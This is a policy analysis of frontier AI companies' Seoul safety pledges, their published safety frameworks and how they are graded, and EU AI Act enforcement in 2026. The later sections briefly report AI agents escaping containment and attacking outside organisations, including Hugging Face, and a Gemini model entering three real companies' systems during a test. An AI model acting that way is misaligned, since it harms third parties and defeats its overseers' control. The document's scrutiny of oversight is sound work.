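Only one of the Seoul pledges, to publish a safety framework, had a deadline. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is not neutral, since it proposed such frameworks in 2023 and helps companies write them, but anyone can repeat its count.

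### Who published a framework, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon appear to have met the February 2025 deadline, most of them only days before it.

The other two frameworks, from xAI and NVIDIA, came later or were incomplete. xAI had only a draft. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) linked to an xAI file whose web address contains the date 20 February, nine days after the summit closed, though xAI may have shown an earlier copy. NVIDIA, which joined the pledge after the original sixteen companies, had a framework by March, but an older version of the list on METR's website still includes it among the companies without one.

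METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of the twenty companies as having published a framework. It names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but METR does not count them. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. Including both would raise the count to fourteen.

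The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update for 2026, covering nine companies with evidence up to 3 June. It found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai), almost sixteen months after the deadline.

Mistral also signed the whole Code, so it may well have an unpublished framework. The Code does not always require a signatory to publish even a summary, so a company could comply with it while breaking its Seoul promise by keeping its framework unpublished. IBM mostly makes smaller models for businesses, and if none of them has systemic risk, the Code does not require it to have a framework.

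### What the frameworks promise

METR checked each framework for nine elements, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for stopping. It took these elements from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), its comparison of three early frameworks by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those companies were almost certain to do well. METR recorded whether each element was present and quoted the passage, but did not grade the passage.

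Three of the nine elements correspond most closely to undertakings II and IV. The table shows the results for December 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
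| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Only six of the twenty Seoul companies had all three elements in a published framework. They are also the only companies with all nine.

A framework can lack an element METR looked for without breaking a pledge. METR looked for capability thresholds, but undertaking II lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk or by the setting in which people use a model. NVIDIA, for example, bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. A framework without conditions for halting is harder to excuse, because undertaking IV expressly covers both development and deployment.

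A "yes" in the table can also stand for a weak promise. METR based its "yes" for OpenAI's halting conditions on the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that this version leaves room to adjust the requirements if competitors act differently. They also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta had weakened its own. By June 2026, four of the six companies with all three elements had retreated from a unilateral pause, including Anthropic, which changed its policy in February 2026. The reviewers did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

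### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report at the end of April. In August 2025, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments.

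Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous safety checks, some done by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The complaint is stronger as a criticism of Google's transparency than as proof of a breach. In undertaking I, companies promise to assess a model before deploying it, but undertaking VII sets no date for telling the public about the assessment. Google could have done all the tests on time and published the results five weeks later without breaching either undertaking. But during those weeks the public had to take Google's word that the tests had happened, which undertaking VII was supposed to prevent.

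Under the Code, the AI Office could have checked the tests in Google's Model Report, which would have settled part of this dispute, but British parliamentarians would still have had no right to read the report.

### Independent gradings

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, they scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason.

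Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

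The low scores do not show that companies broke their Seoul pledges, which did not commit them to matching the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that AI risk management is young. The 54% is a fairer standard because at least one company had already accepted each practice. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, even though appointing a risk officer or involving auditors requires no new science.

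Some of the findings bear directly on the pledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although undertaking II asks for that kind of limit. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. xAI's draft, for example, described procedures that "could be used" to manage safety (quoted in METR's March edition), and its final version describes procedures that xAI "may utilize" (quoted in the December edition).

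The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, used a different method. Seven experts graded companies in six areas, on 37 indicators in all, and the institute averaged their grades without fixed weights. For safety frameworks, the grades in summer 2026 were:

- Anthropic: B-
- OpenAI: C+
- Google DeepMind: C
- Meta: C-
- xAI: D
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: D-
- DeepSeek and Mistral: F

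Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never joined the Seoul commitments. Z.ai had no framework but still scored slightly above a failing grade, partly because reviewers gave it credit for a dedicated safety team. The grades therefore measure somewhat more than the published documents. The institute's overall grades are even less useful for judging whether companies kept the Seoul pledge, because they also cover matters such as the military use of AI and whether a company answered the institute's survey.

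Both assessments ranked Anthropic's framework highest but found serious gaps even in that one. They are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both also rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company with excellent engineers but a vague framework would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed framework could score well until someone found out.

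### What the later summits did with the pledges

These private organisations did the checking that the summits might have done. The governments' declaration in Paris noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not assess which companies had kept them. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made new voluntary promises about sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Neither summit seems to have produced a public, company-by-company review of the Seoul pledges.

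The event that served as the deadline included no official review of the pledges, so a company that missed the deadline faced no official criticism there. The hosts had also shifted their attention from severe risks towards investment and the benefits of AI, which made such a review less likely.

### Frameworks before and after the Code

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, four months before the Commission published the Code, and the same twelve in December. By then, the Code had not led any of the eight remaining companies to publish a framework that METR would count.

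The number of companies with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine with the addition of xAI, which had replaced its draft. The number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight with the addition of NVIDIA, but METR lists no later update of NVIDIA's framework, so METR may have read the same document differently.

The risks that companies cover tell more about the Code's influence. In July 2025, AI Frontiers observed that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks named in the Code. METR's two editions and the documents of 2026 show these changes:

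| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Cyber operations added | Separate framework for California also covers loss of control |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Separate legal framework covers all four risks in the Code |
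| Google DeepMind | The same weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; deceptive models | Harmful manipulation added; misalignment in place of deception | No further change recorded |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | No change | Loss-of-control provisions added |

Manipulation is the most useful risk for separating the Code's effect from that of the Californian law, because only the Code lists it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, then brought manipulation back in a document written for legal compliance. Google DeepMind added manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, two months after the Code came out. It may have had its own reasons, since its researchers had studied manipulation for some time.

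The wording of version 3.0 makes a coincidence less likely, because Google DeepMind evidently wrote parts of it with the Code in mind. The company promises to update the framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been materially undermined". Measure 1.3 of the Code contains the same phrases in the same order. The framework also adopts the Act's term "systemic risk".

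Other signatories of the Code's safety chapter had made few public changes by December 2025. For Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI, METR lists the same risks as in March, which do not include manipulation. METR warns against reading such gaps as violations, because a company may keep separate documents for the regulator. Still, the four companies' published frameworks contained little sign that they had signed the Code.

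### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI explicitly separated its own rules from its legal ones. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one OpenAI must produce under the Code.

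In some ways the legal document is stricter than the voluntary one. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it makes no exception for what competitors do. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further safeguards have reduced that risk enough. The document also assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's provider in the EU.

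OpenAI's published document is weaker in other areas. It calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it, though the confidential version might. The Code requires measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks. The published tiers for cyberattacks refer to "substantial capability uplift" for small organisations, which outsiders cannot measure unless OpenAI specifies a test score or something similar. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code makes independent evaluators the default.

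OpenAI published its own account of how its practices match the Code, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before the Commission could begin fining model providers. The account describes compliance mostly as a continuation of earlier work, citing years of testing before release, published reports on new models, a network of outside testers and the 2023 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its newer framework builds on that work and explains how its practices align with the law.

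The account doesn't mention OpenAI delaying a release or changing a test or threshold because of the Code. This supports the idea that the Code described what a leading developer was already doing. But OpenAI had reason to present itself this way, since admitting to large changes would also mean admitting that its earlier practice was inadequate.

Neither document mentions the Seoul commitments. In its legal framework, OpenAI credits industry practice, technical standards, the new laws and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies.

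### California's second legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes it hard to attribute these changes to the EU alone. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the text METR reproduces, these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework covering their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and internal governance. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

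The central Seoul promise thus became a legal duty for the largest developers. California also requires them to publish the framework itself, which the Code does not.

The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The rule makes published promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises three outside evaluations before every release may be fined if it finishes only two, while a rival that wrote only that it "may consult external experts" could do the same without violating its framework. OpenAI's division between a legal framework and a more ambitious voluntary one is a sensible response to that incentive, whatever its motive.

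Meta's case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the two laws. Meta refused to sign the Code but was still subject to the AI Act. By mid-2026 it had added provisions on loss of control to its framework, and both the Code and California's law cover that risk. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of five companies, including Meta, to approaching deadlines in both the US and the EU.

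### Three explanations

The record fits three accounts of how the pledges and the law affected each other. They overlap, and more than one may be right.

The pledges may have given the law its content. All twelve frameworks existed before the final Code, and nine of them already had capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve appeared after the Seoul summit, most of them close to its deadline, which suggests that the pledge had an effect. But the other three were older, so the Code's drafters may not have needed the pledge.

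The second account is that the law strengthened the pledges. The best evidence for it is Google DeepMind's borrowed wording and the return of manipulation at OpenAI. Mistral's lack of a public framework counts against it, at least as far as the public can see, as does the fact that documents are easier to change than conduct. OpenAI filed an incident report after the attack on Hugging Face, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed none for a later incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI. This does not prove a breach, because it is unclear which incidents a company must report.

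The third account is that companies fell back to the legal minimum once there was one. Four large developers weakened their promises to pause, and OpenAI now describes one of its frameworks as meeting baseline requirements. The timing fits less well, because OpenAI changed its main framework in April 2025, before the final Code, although it could have read the drafts. Anthropic blamed its change on competition and slow governments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so the company was revising the text for many reasons at once.

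The content of the changes is a stronger objection to the third account. A company retreating to the legal minimum would have kept its voluntary policy at least as strict as Measure 4.2, which makes no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic and OpenAI instead loosened their voluntary policies below that level and met the law in other documents. Competition explains the loosening better, and the law may have limited how far it went in practice.

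Decisions about particular models would be better evidence. If a company had planned a release, found the risk unacceptable under its EU framework and waited, the Model Report and the dates of its drafts would show the delay and the reason for it. A delay or extra safeguards only in Europe would also point to EU law, while the same change everywhere could come from the law or the company's own judgement.

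Comparing companies would also help. If the law hardened the pledges, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Code, should have changed more since July 2025 than G42 and Naver, which did not. NVIDIA and Meta are less useful here because California's law may also affect them. The AI Office could make such comparisons using signatories' full frameworks and change logs, but outside researchers must rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

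## How the EU rules are enforced

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had legal means to obtain evidence that companies do not volunteer. The Commission, which includes the Office, can demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), test a model itself (Article 92), require changes or make a provider take a model off the EU market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). It would use these powers in roughly that order.

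The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice". The Office held them throughout the first year that the duties applied and planned to intensify them after August, but until then it could not impose sanctions. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones were forthcoming. The larger providers were reluctant to share even the mandatory training-data summary.

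### From a request to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because the Office cannot judge whether a provider meets its duties without reliable information. The Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer, so it could penalise a company without proving that its model was dangerous.

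If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do so after the scientific panel issues a "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and there seems to be no public record of one so far.

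*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules for these evaluations. Evaluators may get access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The provider may not hamper the tests with technical restrictions. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a provider that saw the test questions could train its next version to pass them.

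The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. That could make recruitment difficult, because many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers.

Article 93 covers what happens when the Commission finds a problem. It can request that the provider:

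- take steps to comply with its duties;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Before requesting a measure, the Office can invite the provider to a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding by decision and close the matter. Signing the Code does not make a provider's commitments legally binding. If the provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

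The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in emergencies, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. This power seems to have a weaker legal basis than the others. An implementing regulation may only fill in the details of a law, and the two articles on which the Commission based this one, 92 and 101, do not appear to mention interim measures. If such an order blocked a product launch, the provider would probably raise this point in court.

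### How large a fine can be

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) summarises it. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion:

3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

This is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €1.2 billion. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million:

3% × €100 million = €3 million

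This is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must take account of commitments under the Code. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up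 to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Critics of turnover-based fines argue that a well-funded company may treat them as a cost of doing business. For any provider with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales. Suppose the provider with €40 billion in turnover estimates a one in four chance that breaking a rule will lead to the maximum fine. The expected cost is €300 million, or less than three days of sales, and reaching the market before a rival could easily be worth more.

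Losing access to the EU market could cost a provider much more than a fine. If, hypothetically, the same provider earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, that would be €8 billion a year, or about €670 million a month. Two months of lost sales would exceed the largest possible fine, and the losses would continue for as long as the restriction did. A provider with several models would lose only part of that revenue if one of them were restricted. A restriction would also cut off European businesses that had built products on the model, so a provider might doubt that the Commission would impose one.

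In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that Google had just stopped favouring its other services in its search results. The timing is slight evidence that even a very rich company may change a product under regulatory pressure, but it does not show how much the fine contributed.

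Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so until then the Commission can hardly fine them for breaches of Articles 53 or 55 that concern those models. This extension matters less as companies replace their older models, except where a newer version legally counts as the same model.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used its new powers for the first time within a month. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, announced this in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

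In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers received no such request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

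The other set, on copyright and training data, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission can check the duty to publish a summary more easily than any question about safety, because it only has to see whether the summary is on the company's website.

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Virkkunen's interview rules that out, since she said on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Mondaq may have used the date of Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests. The 29th was a Saturday, and she posted that weekend, according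 to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission told AFP on 1 September that it had sent information requests to more than thirty companies in all. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received requests on safety and about twenty on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq both reported that the copyright requests alone went to more than thirty companies, but by the Commission's figures that number is the total for both sets. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

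The document was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler said it was less simple than it sounded. "Simple" may have a legal meaning here. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Euractiv described a similar process for this request, in which the Commission has to send a second request if the first goes unanswered before it can fine a company for not replying. According to Virkkunen, the Commission also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so the recipients learned something about its expectations from the request itself.

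### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's security incidents led to a second round. The Financial Express reported that the Commission was already in informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. In mid-September, a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests about the attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, said the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

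KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that each company received two requests for information and replied on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

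By then, no fine, recall or other measure against a model provider had become public. The Commission had also not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or proceedings that could lead to a fine.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the first dispute will probably be about whether the Act applies to models during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest this point. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, wrote that current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected their claim and said the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

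Regnier's condition may explain why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. But the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) contains no such condition, so the Commission would need another argument for why the exclusion doesn't apply. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would work best for a model already on the EU market.

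Timing is a separate difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine model providers. EU law generally does not allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the act. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case against a company that let a failing continue after 2 August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment, or that gave a misleading answer to one of its requests. It could also look at later incidents, including the one in OpenAI's training run in September.

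Other companies may face similar questions. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a Google cybersecurity test. The reports of planned proceedings name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus took effect a few days before the Commission's powers over model providers began. It did not change those providers' duties or deadlines, or the limits on fines under Article 101.

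The main change for the AI Office is that it now supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies therefore have fewer regulators to deal with, but the Office has more work. National authorities still supervise most other systems.

For these systems, Article 75a lets the Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 do not give it the same right of entry for models. This difference could matter in cases like those of 2026, where much of the evidence is inside the company and concerns a model that customers may never have used. An inspection concerning a system might produce evidence about the model behind it, but the company could object that the Office was using its powers over systems to get around the limits on its powers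 over models.

The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They don't change what frontier model developers have to do about severe risks.

### The AI Office's staff and expertise

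An article in Agence Europe reported that the Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but in October AFP put the Office's total at around 125. The reports do not explain the difference, which may come from how they counted vacancies or seconded staff. By AFP's count, the Office still had fewer staff than the 140 Thierry Breton had mentioned in May 2024.

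Forty safety staff would allow four for each of the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models. Staff have to read long Model Reports, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations, while a provider can assign far more people to a single case. Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks and called for political backing, operational independence and technical staff. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that the Office needed "far more people and technical expertise".

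The Commission can call on the scientific panel, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. According to etailment, the Commission is also preparing secure environments where it can test models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. These environments would reduce its dependence on the companies' own results. Virkkunen acknowledged that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them well takes expertise and time.

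The Office also receives tips through the whistleblower channel and a complaints procedure for businesses that build on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that, under Article 89(2), such a business can report that the model's provider has infringed its duties. These businesses see how a model behaves in real products, but one that depends on a single supplier may hesitate to complain about that supplier.

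### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading providers are American, and the US government has opposed EU action against them. In 2025 it objected to the draft Code. After the Commission fined Google in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. That fine was unrelated to the AI Act, but a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic might provoke a similar response. Bloomberg expected the planned proceedings to increase tensions.

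There is no public evidence that the Commission has dropped or softened a step under the AI Act because of the tariff threat. It sent its first requests for information about a month after the Google fine, then sent questions to two of the best-known American developers. But such requests are the mildest of its formal powers. A decision to fine a company or restrict a model would be a much harder test of whether the threat affects enforcement. If that decision is long delayed, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the reason is careful legal work or political caution.

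The US government can also affect enforcement more directly. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. AFP linked the delay to US export control orders and quoted an unnamed EU official who admitted that it could happen again. In June the Commission could only request access, but it can now demand it under Article 92. A company that faced both such a demand and a US export ban would have to break one law to obey the other. The Commission could fine the company for refusing access, but would still not have tested the model.

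Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the main AI developers on slowing the technology's growth, so the Commission may be negotiating with the same companies it is investigating. This would not necessarily weaken enforcement, but a company that joined the talks would have some reason to expect goodwill in return.

### When a company breaks a Seoul pledge

These powers apply to a broken Seoul commitment only if the same conduct also infringes the AI Act. Otherwise, the usual consequences are bad publicity, questions from members of parliament and a loss of trust among customers, staff and investors. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge, the company answered with a statement, and the commitments did not require it to do more.

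Publicity can work faster than enforcement. A journalist does not need to prove that the AI Act covers a model in testing, wait 21 days for a reply or worry about American tariffs. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, whereas the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. It is unclear whether public pressure caused the pause. Publicity works only on what outsiders find out, so a company that keeps an unfavourable test result to itself has little to fear from it. Under the Act, the Commission can ask for that result and fine the company for hiding it.
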